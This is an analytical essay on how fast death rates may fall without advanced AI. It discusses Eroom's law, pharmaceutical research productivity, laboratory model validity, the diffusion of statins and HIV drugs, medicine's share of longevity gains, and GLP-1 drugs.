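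If the whole world had Europe's infant death rate, about 3 million fewer babies would die each year. Each would live roughly 75 years longer, so global life expectancy at birth would rise by about 1.7 years. That is two fifths of the gain the UN expects over 30 years, and doctors in Europe already know how to achieve it.

India shows how quickly a poor country can catch up. In figures collected by the Social Security Administration, India's life expectancy rose from 53.6 years in 1980 to 72.0 in 2023, or 4.3 years per decade, while American life expectancy rose by 1.1 years per decade. The gap between the two countries shrank from 20 years to just over 6. India could make most of this progress with vaccines, antibiotics, cleaner water and better care at birth, all of which richer countries already had.

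The Global Burden of Disease researchers expect the largest future gains in regions such as sub-Saharan Africa, where infections, malnutrition and conditions of pregnancy and birth caused 60% of the healthy years of life lost (DALYs) in 2022. They expect that share to fall to 36% by 2050, but warn that this decline depends on continued investment. A global baseline therefore depends partly on budgets and public health programmes, which could fall short even if medical research goes well.

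Catching up will also become harder. Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, caused 74% of deaths worldwide in 2023, up from 58% in 2000, according to World Health Organization estimates in *Public health round-up*. In low-income countries, communicable diseases caused less than half of deaths for the first time. Blood pressure pills are cheap but work only if people take them for decades, and cancer care needs hospitals and specialists that a vaccination campaign does not.

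Global life expectancy at birth is an imperfect measure for the person-affecting view, because it rises when infant mortality falls, which doesn't help people who have already survived infancy. To the extent that the forecast gain comes from saving babies born later, it overstates how much ordinary medicine will help today's adults.

The growth of Africa's population has the opposite effect. Africa has 19% of the world's people today. If that share rose to 25% while life expectancy on every continent stayed the same, the average across the world's population would fall by about 0.7 years. The global figure can therefore understate the progress that people now alive will experience. Using death rates by age and region would avoid both problems.

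### How good past forecasts have been

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions, depending on the country and the period. The Lee–Carter method, for example, predicted death rates that were too high for the leading countries, but its predictions for the United States now look too low.

The Social Security trustees were too pessimistic about death rates among older people. In 1999 they assumed that death rates above age 65 would eventually fall by 0.50% a year. The median answer at a Society of Actuaries seminar two years earlier was 0.60%, and the 1999 technical panel recommended 0.99%. The actual decline from 1999 to 2024 averaged 1.06% a year, even with the pandemic. The trustees' figure was for the 50 years after 2023, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that the panel judged the trend better.

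The trustees made the opposite mistake for younger adults, expecting death rates to fall when they rose. By 2008 they had raised their long-run assumption for ages 15 to 64 to a decline of 1.00% a year. Between 2009 and 2024, the death rate of people aged 15 to 49 rose by 0.47% a year, as drug overdoses and other violent or accidental deaths increased.

The American record also shows how much depends on the number of years that forecasters extrapolate. Adjusted for age and sex, the death rate was 2,684 per 100,000 in 1900, 1,562 in 1950 and 776 in 2024. A forecaster in 1950 who extended the average yearly percentage decline since 1900 would have predicted 701 for 2024. The true rate was 11% higher, a difference equivalent to only about one year of life expectancy.

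Shorter trends would have misled forecasters. The death rate hardly changed between 1954 and 1968, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted almost no progress. By 2024 the rate had fallen by 46%, adding more than six years to life expectancy. Extending the rapid decline of 1999–2009 would have overestimated life expectancy in 2024 by nearly two years. This evidence comes from one country, examined with hindsight, but it is a good reason to distrust forecasts based mainly on the last ten or fifteen years, including the discouraging ones made since 2010.

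The Global Burden of Disease researchers tested their model on the years 2010 to 2019, comparing its errors with those of a forecast that death rates would stay at their 2009 level. That forecast is easy to beat when death rates are falling in most countries. The researchers acknowledge that their data, which begin in 1990, cover too few years to test forecasts 20 or 30 years ahead.

Even a forecast that gets the long-run average right may be wrong about the years in which AI is delayed. Among Americans over 65, death rates fell by 1.72% a year between 1936 and 1954, rose slightly until 1968, and then fell by 1.86% a year until 1982. The actuaries attribute the first decline largely to antibiotics and better living standards, and the second to new treatments and to Medicare, the public insurance that gave older people access to them. During a ten-year delay, ordinary progress would reduce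 death rates among older people by 17% if it matched the pace of 1968–1982, but would not reduce them at all if the period resembled 1954–1968.

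## Why new drugs have become more expensive to discover

Most official forecasts assume that future medical advances will lower death rates about as much as past ones did, or somewhat less. The most striking evidence for the lower estimate is that the drug industry now gets far fewer new medicines from each dollar of research than it did in 1950.

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by the industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues, compared the industry's research spending, adjusted for inflation, with the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of approvals that a billion dollars bought fell by half about every nine years. They called this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips over much of the same period.

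The number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending halved every nine years for 60 years, which is a fall by a factor of 2^(60/9), or about 100. Munos (2009) examined the roughly 1,200 new drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950 and found that the yearly number had stayed essentially constant. The fall therefore came from higher research spending, which companies had to raise by about 8% a year on top of inflation to keep the number of new drugs constant.

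Eroom's law also leaves out public money. Cleary, Jackson and Ledley (2021) traced funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main US government funder of medical research, for published research related to the 356 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2019. The full cost of a new drug is therefore higher than what the industry spends.

The decline is puzzling because researchers' tools improved enormously over the same decades. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. The causes of the decline must have been strong enough to outweigh these gains. They must also have grown stronger over time, according to Scannell's OECD essay, *Eroom's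 Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. The 2012 paper proposed four main causes: competition from good existing drugs, increasingly cautious regulators, a habit of spending more, and too much faith in laboratory screening.

### Good old drugs and cautious regulators

Scannell's team called competition from existing drugs the "better than the Beatles" problem. Musicians would struggle to sell new songs if each had to be better than the Beatles, all the Beatles' songs were free, and nobody tired of them. Drug companies face a similar problem when a patent expires and other manufacturers sell generic copies, often for about a tenth of the original price. About a third of American prescriptions were for generics in 1994, and more than 90% are now. Companies launched nearly all antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, so a new drug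 of either kind has to compete with cheap ones that already work.

The recent success of obesity drugs fits this explanation, because there was no good cheap drug for obesity before them. Every year, the consultancy Deloitte forecasts sales of the drugs that large companies have in late-stage development. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* reports that obesity drugs made up about 25% of forecast sales in the 2025 estimate, up from 1% in the 2022 estimate. Most of these obesity drugs are GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite.

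Competition from old drugs lowers the value of a new one without making it harder to discover. It raises the cost of research indirectly, by pushing companies towards diseases that researchers have failed for decades to treat well, such as advanced Alzheimer's and some cancers that have spread. Of the four causes, this is the least worrying for death rates. If nobody can improve on a cheap blood pressure pill, the industry produces one fewer new drug, but patients still have the pill. However, further falls in death rates increasingly have to come from the diseases that are hardest to treat.

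Regulators have also become more demanding. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, a 1962 American law required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The 2012 paper argued that regulators tighten their rules after each scandal but seldom relax them when nothing goes wrong. Ethical standards have risen too. Scannell writes that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as "experimental material", which may have been extremely productive but would horrify people today. Part of the higher cost has paid for drugs that are better tested than those the FDA approved in the 1960s.

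The pandemic gave some idea of what looser rules might achieve. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that average development times fell in 2021. But regulatory flexibility coincided with extraordinary investment and advance agreement on trial plans, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from looser rules.

Caution is unlikely to be the main cause of Eroom's law. Most of the cost of a new drug comes from candidates that failed, and candidates are more likely to fail in clinical trials today than in the 1970s. Stricter standards explain some of those failures, but approving drugs that don't help patients would lower the cost per approved drug without saving any lives.

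### Spending habits and laboratory screening

The 2012 paper called the industry's spending habits the "throw money at it" tendency. Companies race to be first with a new kind of drug, so they add staff and projects whenever their rivals do. For decades they could afford it. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were roughly twice its research spending, but research spending now exceeds profits.

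Later evidence suggests that companies spend much of this money in areas where many rivals already work. According to Deloitte, 17 of the 20 large companies it studies compete in cancer. In 2018 companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials. They had selected these compounds with laboratory models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considers inadequate. He blames weak incentives to improve these models. A company can patent a new molecule, but if it invests in a better model and uses it to discover how to treat a disease, its rivals can copy the approach once early trials show that it works.

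Deloitte estimates that the yearly return on drug research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.5% in 2019, while the cost per drug rose from $1.19 billion to nearly $2 billion. If waste were the main problem, falling returns should have pushed companies to cut some of it. Either companies were very slow to change their habits or the research was becoming harder.

Scannell has since focused mostly on the fourth cause, over-reliance on laboratory screening. Drug researchers used to try compounds on sick animals or on patients. More recently, companies have tended to choose a single protein they think contributes to a disease and use machines to test vast numbers of compounds against it. This is much faster, but it helps only if success in the laboratory predicts success in patients.

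Scannell and Bosley studied the problem mathematically. Suppose that A of the candidates would succeed as medicines if a company developed them fully, and that U would not. After a laboratory test, the ratio of good to bad candidates among those that pass is

A/U × (share of good candidates that pass)/(share of bad candidates that pass)

Suppose, for instance, that one candidate in a thousand is good. If a test passes 80% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad ones, about 7% of those that pass will be good. If it passes 50% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, only about 1% will be. Putting ten times as many compounds through the worse test yields ten times as many good candidates, but also ten times as many bad ones, some of which will fail only after expensive trials. Raising the pass mark helps little when scores have little to do with results in patients, because the highest scorers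 are then hardly better than the rest.

Scannell and Bosley define a test's predictive validity as the correlation between its scores and patients' results. They found that raising it by 0.1, for example from 0.5 to 0.6, can improve the choice of candidates as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many. In one of their examples, a tenth of candidates are good and researchers apply four tests in a row. If the tests have a correlation of 0.9 with patients' results and with one another, researchers screen 22 candidates for each good one they find, and 9% of those they select are bad. If the correlations are 0.3, they screen about 739 for each good one, and 52% of those they select are bad.

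Scannell, Bosley and colleagues give historical cases in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. Around 1930, researchers looking for antibacterial drugs tested a few hundred compounds on infected animals and had more success than companies that screened about ten million compounds against individual bacterial targets around 2000. Researchers could not practically develop drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly until they learned to make its genetic material copy itself in cell cultures. They could then screen and improve such drugs, which transformed treatment of the disease.

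Faster but less predictive screening could explain why better tools have helped so little, but it can explain a 60-year decline only if predictive validity kept falling. Scannell and Bosley suggest why it might have. Good laboratory models tend to fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Models of stomach acid secretion, for example, led researchers to safe and effective drugs that became cheap generics, so companies had little reason to use the models again. Poor models, such as many of the cell lines in cancer research, can stay in use for decades because they never lead to drugs good enough to end the search. The models that remain in use therefore get worse on average. This connects screening to the Beatles problem, since the same successful drugs compete with new ones and make the best models redundant.

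A common, simpler explanation is that researchers have already found the easy drugs. Scannell and Bosley object that this is circular if the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that finding them costs more. They also think it underestimates how difficult past discoveries were. In their account, good models have run short, but chemists still have a practically unlimited number of molecules to try.

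Other research confirms that laboratory findings often mislead. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* cites a study of 15,000 pairings of a drug mechanism with a disease, which found very high success rates for one class of stomach acid drugs and very low rates in cancer. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that industry scientists tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and could reproduce the main findings of only six. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomised human trials.

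These failure rates show that laboratory research is unreliable now, but the theory also requires it to have been more reliable in 1950, which they don't show. Its reliability is nearly impossible to measure directly, because companies don't test rejected candidates in patients and so never learn how many would have worked. Scannell and colleagues compare predictive validity to dark matter in cosmology, which explains a good deal but is very hard to observe. Of the four causes, falling predictive validity still seems the best explanation for a long and steady decline, because its effect grows with each successful drug. *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025) now places it at the centre of the problem.

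### Measuring research by the years of life it saves

Eroom's law is a poor guide to how much medical research reduces death rates, because it counts every approved drug equally. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 protected billions of people, while most new drugs offer only small improvements. Eroom's law also leaves out better surgery and new uses for old drugs.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured years of life saved instead. Charles Jones is the economist whose model of AI's risks depends so heavily on death rates. The paper examined whether research productivity, meaning useful results per unit of research effort, was falling across the economy, with cancer and heart disease as two of its test cases.

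Their measure starts from a constant-hazard model. Let δ₁ be the death rate from the disease in question and δ₂ the death rate from everything else. Life expectancy, LE, is then 1/(δ₁ + δ₂), and a small fall in δ₁ raises it by

ΔLE = δ₁/(δ₁ + δ₂) × LE × (proportional fall in δ₁)

The gain equals the share of deaths caused by the disease, times the years a person loses by dying of it, times the proportional fall in its death rate. Other researchers had shown that this formula also works when death rates rise with age, apart from a correction that is often small. Bloom and colleagues took the years remaining at each age from real mortality data. Assuming that nobody ages would have greatly overstated the years lost per death.

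In the United States in 1999–2001, cancer caused about 22% of deaths, and each cancer death took away roughly 14 years of life. A 1% fall in the cancer death rate therefore added 0.22 × 14 × 0.01, or about 0.03 years, to the average life. That is 11 days per person, or about 31 years of life per 1,000 people.

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by counting publications about each disease in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and then by counting only reports of clinical trials. They estimated progress against cancer from the share of patients over 50 who survived five years after diagnosis, and progress against heart disease from the death rate among people aged 55 to 64. Research productivity is the years of life saved each year divided by the number of publications or trials.

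| | All cancers, 1975–2006 | Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Heart disease, 1968–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications per year | up 3.5-fold | up 5.9-fold | up 5.1-fold |
| Years of life saved per publication | down 1.2-fold | down 8.2-fold | down 5.3-fold |
| Clinical trials per year | up 14.1-fold | up 16.3-fold | up 24.2-fold |
| Years of life saved per trial | down 4.8-fold | down 22.6-fold | down 25.3-fold |
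| Total years of life saved per year, end compared with start | 2.9 times | 0.7 times | about the same |

The last row can be calculated from the others. For all cancers, there were 3.5 times as many publications, but the years of life saved per publication were lower by a factor of 1.2, so 2.9 times as many years were saved in total (3.5 ÷ 1.2). The figures for trials give the same result.

Productivity in cancer research rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then dropped sharply. Each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. The total saved each year peaked at more than 100 years of life per 1,000 people around 1990 and fell to about 60 in the 2000s. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in at least some fields, discoveries become easier before they become harder.

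The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Survival after diagnosis improves when doctors find tumours earlier, even if patients die at the same age as before. The spread of breast screening in the 1980s may therefore have exaggerated progress at that time and made the later decline look steeper. Deaths from heart disease also fall when people give up smoking, regardless of how many trials researchers run. The number of publications reflects academic habits as well as scientific effort. For cancer as a whole, the fall in productivity is slight if one counts all publications and nearly fivefold if one counts only trials, and it's not obvious which measure is better.

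### Whether the decline has ended

In the past 15 years or so, the industry has done better on some measures. The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, but it approved 46 in 2025. In Bloom and colleagues' data, approvals per unit of research fell to one-eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to one-fifth of that level by 2014.

The improvement fits Scannell's theory, because genetics has given researchers better models of some diseases. When a single faulty gene causes an illness, they can identify the right patients and reproduce the fault in the laboratory. Drug Target Review cites Vertex and Regeneron as companies that concentrate on diseases with unusually strong genetic evidence. But many of these diseases are rare, and as approvals rose, the number of eligible patients per new drug fell. A drug for a few thousand people counts as much towards Eroom's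 law as the cholesterol drug Zocor, though it can do far less to lower a country's death rate. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes usually matter less.

*The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review in *Drug Discovery Today*, puts the cost of a novel drug at more than $3.5 billion. It draws on the finances of the 200 largest drug companies, approvals of novel drugs and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It finds that efficiency has recently stabilised after five decades of decline, but that too many drugs still fail in late-stage trials for the industry to achieve a sustained recovery. Such failures are to be expected if laboratory models remain poor, because companies then learn that a drug doesn't work only after paying for large trials.

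Deloitte's estimate of the return on research rose from a low of 1.2% in 2022 to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs and closely related combinations, the 2025 return would have been 2.9%, down from 3.8% the year before. Leaving out the biggest success is a harsh test, since the industry has always relied on a few very profitable drugs, but it does show that most companies haven't found a better way to do research. The median return across the 20 companies hardly changed, rising from 3.8% to 4.0%.

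These are a consultancy's estimates, based partly on analysts' forecasts of future sales. They measure profits, which can rise because a drug is expensive or popular as well as because it saves lives. The 2022 low occurred partly because Covid-19 products had moved from development to the market and so dropped out of the calculation.

Deloitte's cost estimates are more useful for judging Eroom's law. The average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch, including failures, rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. US consumer prices rose by nearly half over those years, so the real increase was about 50%, or just under 3% a year. Under Eroom's law it would have been 8% a year. This suggests that research costs are still rising, but much more slowly than before 2010. The comparison is rough, because Deloitte's group of companies grew from 12 to 20. The result also depends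 on the end year, since the estimate jumped by 20% in 2025 as 17 of the 20 companies raised their research spending while the number of drugs in late development fell by 4.6%.

The number of drugs in development also fell recently. *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (Lloyd, 2026), published by the drug-development data company Citeline, counted 22,940 at the start of 2026, 3.9% fewer than a year earlier. It describes the fall as the first since the mid-1990s, although its own chart also shows a drop of 24 drugs in 2011. Much of the latest fall comes from how Citeline counted. It stopped removing inactive projects while rebuilding its database in 2024, which probably inflated the 2025 figure, and then cleared the backlog. Even allowing for this, the total seems to have been flat since 2024 after decades of growth, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30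 years*.

A flat total does not necessarily mean fewer new treatments. The fall came almost entirely from drugs that had not yet reached human trials. The number in the final phase of trials rose by 8.8%, and Lloyd expected 2025 to set a record for launches of new drugs worldwide. The total number of drugs in development is also not a good predictor of approvals, since it nearly quadrupled between 2001 and 2026 while American approvals grew far more slowly.

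Artificial intelligence has not yet changed these trends much. In his OECD essay, Scannell expected the AI tools then available to have only a modest effect in the near term, because they help most with chemistry, while the data on how diseases work in patients are too poor to train accurate systems. AI research has moved quickly since then, but Deloitte's latest report finds that companies still have not saved much time or money by using AI. If AI tools began to predict which drugs will work in patients, the baseline rate of medical progress would rise.

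### Why falling productivity need not slow progress

It is tempting to conclude from Eroom's law that medical progress must be slowing down. This skips a step, because progress depends on the amount of research as well as on its productivity:

years of life saved per year = research effort × research productivity

The growth rate of years of life saved is approximately the growth rate of publications plus the growth rate of years saved per publication. In heart disease, the number of publications grew by 3.6% a year between 1968 and 2011, while the years of life saved per publication fell by 3.7% a year. These almost cancelled out, so Americans gained about as many years of life from falling heart disease deaths at the end of the period as at the beginning, even though each publication saved only about a fifth as many. Cancer research saved nearly three times as many years of life in 2006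 as in 1975, although its productivity fell. Breast cancer was the only case in which research effort didn't grow fast enough to make up for falling productivity.

The same was true of medicine as a whole. The American death rate, adjusted for age, halved between 1950 and 2019, a period that includes the 60 years when drug research became a hundred times less efficient. A forecast that extends this trend therefore already reflects both falling research productivity and the growth in effort that made up for it. Anyone who lowers such a forecast because of Eroom's law is counting the fall in productivity twice, unless they have reason to think research effort will grow more slowly than it used to.

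Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. If productivity in heart disease research kept falling by 3.7% a year and effort stopped growing, the years of life saved each year would halve in about 19 years. If effort grew by 2% a year, the years of life saved would fall by 1.7% a year and be 29% lower after two decades. Suppose life expectancy is rising by 1.1 years per decade, as it does when adult death rates fall by 1% a year. If that gain depended entirely on research of this kind, a 29% fall would reduce it to about 0.8 years per decade. The real slowdown would be smaller, because death rates also fall for other reasons, such as less smoking and wider access to existing treatments.

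There are some reasons to expect research effort to grow more slowly. Drug companies already spend more on research than they earn in profits, so they can't keep raising that spending much faster than their income, as they did after the 1960s. The Social Security actuaries argue that American health spending, which ultimately pays for much of this research, will also have to grow more slowly. Research in other countries could make up some of the difference. Citeline counted 4,488 new drug candidates in 2025, of which 1,373 originated in China and 1,809 in the United States.

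Recent data don't show whether progress has begun to slow for this reason. Bloom and colleagues found no slowdown in the growth of American life expectancy, which had risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950, but their data end soon after that growth stalled around 2010. Part of the stall was due to heart disease, but even that part could have come from obesity or poor use of existing treatments rather than less productive research.

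The equation also bears on Kelsey Piper's argument that advanced AI could provide a thousand times the present research effort. Such a sudden increase could speed up progress enormously at first, but researchers would use up the easier discoveries sooner, so progress would not stay a thousand times faster. If Scannell is right about laboratory models, the gain would depend mainly on whether AI could build better ones, because with today's models even an enormous number of AI researchers would propose many drugs that fail in patients. Human researchers could also build better models, as they did for hepatitis C, and each success would leave less for AI to add.

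## How research lowers death rates, and how long it takes

A discovery lowers death rates only when large numbers of people use it, which often happens decades after the first laboratory result. Statins, the pills that lower cholesterol, are a well-documented example.

### Statins, from a mould to the medicine cabinet

By the late 1960s, biochemists knew which enzyme controls how fast the liver makes cholesterol, and several studies had linked high cholesterol to heart attacks. Akira Endo, a biochemist at the Japanese drug company Sankyo, guessed that some fungi might produce a substance that blocks the enzyme. In *A historical perspective on the discovery of statins* (2010), Endo recalls that his team began testing fungi in April 1971. They tested 3,800 strains before finding an active substance, but it damaged the kidneys. In July 1973 they isolated compactin, a better substance and the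 first statin, from a mould on rice from a Kyoto grain shop.

Compactin then failed to lower cholesterol in rats, so the British company Beecham, which had found the same compound, gave up on it as a cholesterol drug. Endo's team took two years to discover that rats respond by making eight to ten times as much of the enzyme, which cancels out the drug's effect. In 1976 they tried compactin on hens, whose cholesterol fell by half. In February 1978 a doctor in Osaka gave it to the first patient, an 18-year-old woman with an inherited cholesterol disorder. The rats are an example of the misleading laboratory models that Jack Scannell blames for the high cost of new drugs.

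The American company Merck isolated a related compound, lovastatin, in September 1978, according to Cheshire and Akbar's *Akira Endo* (2024). Merck then stopped its human trials because of rumours that compactin had caused cancer in dogs. In a large trial of clofibrate, an older drug for blood fats, patients taking the drug had died at a higher rate than those on a placebo, and researchers had become pessimistic about treating cholesterol with drugs (Junod, *Statins*, 2007). Opinion changed in January 1984, when a trial of another drug in 3,806 men showed that lowering cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years reduced heart attacks and heart disease deaths by 19%. Merck resumed work two months later, and lovastatin went on sale in 1987.

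The FDA approved lovastatin because it lowered cholesterol, without waiting for evidence that it saved lives. That evidence came in 1994, when a Scandinavian trial of another statin, simvastatin, found that heart patients who took it were 30% less likely to die. According to CDC's *Statistics on Statin Use*, 2% of Americans aged 45 and over took a statin in 1988–1994, and 25% did in 2005–2008. Use was still growing 25 years after approval, rising from 18% to 26% of adults aged 40 and over between 2003 and 2012 (Gu, Paulose-Ram and colleagues, *Prescription Cholesterol-lowering Medication Use in Adults Aged 40 and Over*, 2014).

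The effect on deaths also built up slowly. Ford, Ajani and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*, estimate that statins for people without heart disease explained 4.9% of the fall in coronary deaths over those 20 years, and statins for heart attack survivors another 1.4%. Together these uses prevented about 21,000 deaths in 2000, 27 years after Endo isolated compactin.

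Drugs against HIV reduced deaths much faster than statins did. Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020), in *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care*, note that 71% of the fall in American HIV deaths between the peak in 1994–95 and 2015 came in 1996 and 1997, when combinations of antiviral drugs first became widely available. Many patients were already close to death, and the drugs were extremely effective. Doctors prescribing statins, by contrast, had to persuade millions of people who felt well to take a daily pill to prevent a heart attack years later.

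### The often-quoted 17 years

Writers on medical research often say that findings take 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 studies of such delays. Three of them arrived at 17 years, but each measured a different part of the process. One of the three added up other researchers' estimates for successive stages, and the range in just one of those estimates means the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years. Only one of the 23 studies followed findings all the way into medical practice.

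Research is worth much more when the delay is shorter. Morris and colleagues cite a study of British research on cardiovascular disease, which estimated that the health benefits alone gave a yearly return of 9% with a delay of 17 years, 13% with a delay of 10 years, and 6% with a delay of 25. But quick adoption isn't always good. Doctors gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years without any evidence that it worked.

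Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take*, traced seven innovations from discovery until national policy promoted their wide use in Britain. The blood pressure drug amlodipine took 23 years and the antipsychotic olanzapine 20. Screening for swollen abdominal arteries took 26 years, and cognitive behavioural therapy for depression took 49. Much of the delay can come after a drug enters its final trials. Amlodipine reached them within six years, but another 17 passed before national policy supported its wide use. The 20 years or so that the two drugs took is not a reliable average, because the researchers chose the cases partly for the good records they expected to find, and patients could get both drugs before official guidelines recommended them.

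### How long trials take now

*Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), by the clinical research company IQVIA, puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so the median fell in 2024 and then rose above its 2023 level in 2025. Companies took 16.3 months to recruit patients for a trial, up from 14.9 the year before. The gap between one trial and the next also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

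*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives a similar total of 10.5 years for 2011–2020 and divides it by stage. Phase I, which mainly tests safety, took 2.3 years. Phase II, which tests for signs that the drug works, took 3.6 years, and the large Phase III trials took 3.3. Regulators then took 1.3 years to decide.

Other counts are lower. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* examined 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. The median time from the application to begin human trials to the request for approval was 6.0 years for drugs in the FDA's faster programmes and 7.2 years for the rest. The agency's review added about a year. These figures probably differ from IQVIA's because the two counts include different drugs and measure from different starting points.

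### What share of past gains came from medicine

American life expectancy rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015. To estimate how much each cause of death contributed, Buxbaum and colleagues started with 1990 death rates and changed the rate for one cause at a time to its later level. They then divided the effect of the twelve most important causes among public health (which includes less smoking and safer cars), drugs and other medical care. For this they used published statistical models when available, and otherwise new models, a survey of doctors or their own judgement.

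| Cause of death | Years of life expectancy gained | Public health | Drugs | Other medical care | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.76 | 39% | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Lung cancer | 0.34 | 81% | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| Stroke | 0.33 | 32% | 60% | 8% | – |
| Infant deaths | 0.28 | 39% | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.24 | – | 76% | 24% | – |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 0.19 | 90% | – | 10% | – |
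| Breast cancer | 0.13 | – | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| Accidental poisoning and overdose | −0.32 | 4% | 96% | – | – |

Public health accounted for 44% of the 3.3-year gain in life expectancy, drugs for 35% and other medical care for 13%. Unexplained changes, mainly a rise in recorded dementia deaths, took away 7%, and causes of death outside the top twelve made up the remaining 15%. So drugs and other medical care together added about 1.6 years over 25 years, or 0.6 years per decade.

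The split depends heavily on how one classifies deaths. Buxbaum and colleagues counted opioid overdoses, including those from heroin and illegal fentanyl, against drugs. If they had counted them as a failure of public health, the two shares would have swapped, with 44% for drugs and 35% for public health. They also credited public health with any fall in stroke deaths that their model of treatments didn't explain. The period matters too, and they think a study of the 1980s would have given more credit to surgery and other procedures. The American drug industry's trade association funded the work, although the main estimate gives the largest share to public health.

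Ford and colleagues examined coronary disease in more detail. If death rates had stayed at their 1980 level, 341,745 more Americans aged 25 to 84 would have died of it in 2000 than actually did. To explain the difference, they estimated the effect of each treatment separately:

deaths prevented = patients × share treated × reduction in risk × one-year death rate

In 2000, for example, 102,280 men aged 55 to 64 went to hospital with a heart attack. About 84% received aspirin, which lowers the risk of death by 15%. The expected one-year death rate for such men was 5.4%, so aspirin prevented 696 deaths in this group (102,280 × 0.84 × 0.15 × 0.054).

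The estimate for changes in risk factors such as blood pressure starts from the number of deaths in 1980. Among women aged 55 to 64, 26,352 died of coronary disease that year. Their average systolic blood pressure fell by 3.09 points over the next two decades, and each one-point fall lowers the risk by about 3.5%. The fall therefore prevented (1 − e^(−0.035 × 3.09)) × 26,352, or 2,701, deaths.

Treatments explained 47% of the fall in deaths and changes in risk factors explained 44%, leaving 9% unexplained. Bypass surgery and angioplasty, which opens blocked arteries, contributed only about 7%. Rising obesity and diabetes cancelled out part of the gain from lower cholesterol, lower blood pressure and less smoking.

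These percentages are less precise than they look. When Ford and colleagues set every input to the low or high end of its plausible range, the share due to treatments ranged from 19% to 94%. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But the model may overstate the share due to treatments, because it assumes that treatments work as well in ordinary patients as in trials and may count some patients twice. Buxbaum and colleagues used an updated version of the same model for heart disease and stroke, so the broad agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

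The economist Frank Lichtenberg credits new drugs with much more, attributing 73% of the rise in life expectancy between 2000 and 2009 to the use of newer drugs in *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Longevity Growth in 30 Developing and High-Income Countries* (2014). His studies compare countries, states or diseases that gained more new drugs with those that gained fewer. In *Do New Drugs Increase Life Expectancy?* (2009), Dean Baker and Adriane Fugh-Berman criticised his study of American states for how it measured the newness of drugs and for leaving out other influences on health. Places that adopt new drugs quickly often have better hospitals and healthier habits too, and it is easy in such comparisons to mistake the effects of these for effects of the drugs. Estimates based on trial results seem more trustworthy, despite their assumptions.

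Medicine's share of the gains also differs from research's share, because research changed people's behavior as well as their medical care. Many people quit smoking because researchers had linked it to cancer, and parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their stomachs because studies had shown the danger. Much of the progress after 1990 came from wider use of existing knowledge. Statins were on the market by 1987, and the dangers of smoking and the value of seat belts had been known for longer. The HIV drug combinations were the main exception, since they were new and saved lives quickly.

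### GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs could become as important as statins. The FDA approved the first for diabetes in 2005 and a stronger one, semaglutide, for obesity in 2021. *Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Obesity without Diabetes* (Lincoff et al., 2023) reports a trial of 17,604 overweight or obese people aged 45 and over who had cardiovascular disease but not diabetes. Over an average of about 40 months, 4.3% of those on semaglutide died, compared with 5.2% on a placebo. That is a 19% lower death rate, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The trial's plan was to test for a difference in cardiovascular deaths before total deaths, and the difference in cardiovascular deaths narrowly missed statistical significance, so the difference in total deaths was not formally tested.

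Americans have taken up these drugs much faster than they took up statins. In polls by the health research organisation KFF, the share of adults who said they were taking one rose from 6% in May 2024 to 12% in November 2025. Many users are younger and healthier than the trial's patients, so the drugs will prevent fewer deaths among them in the near term.

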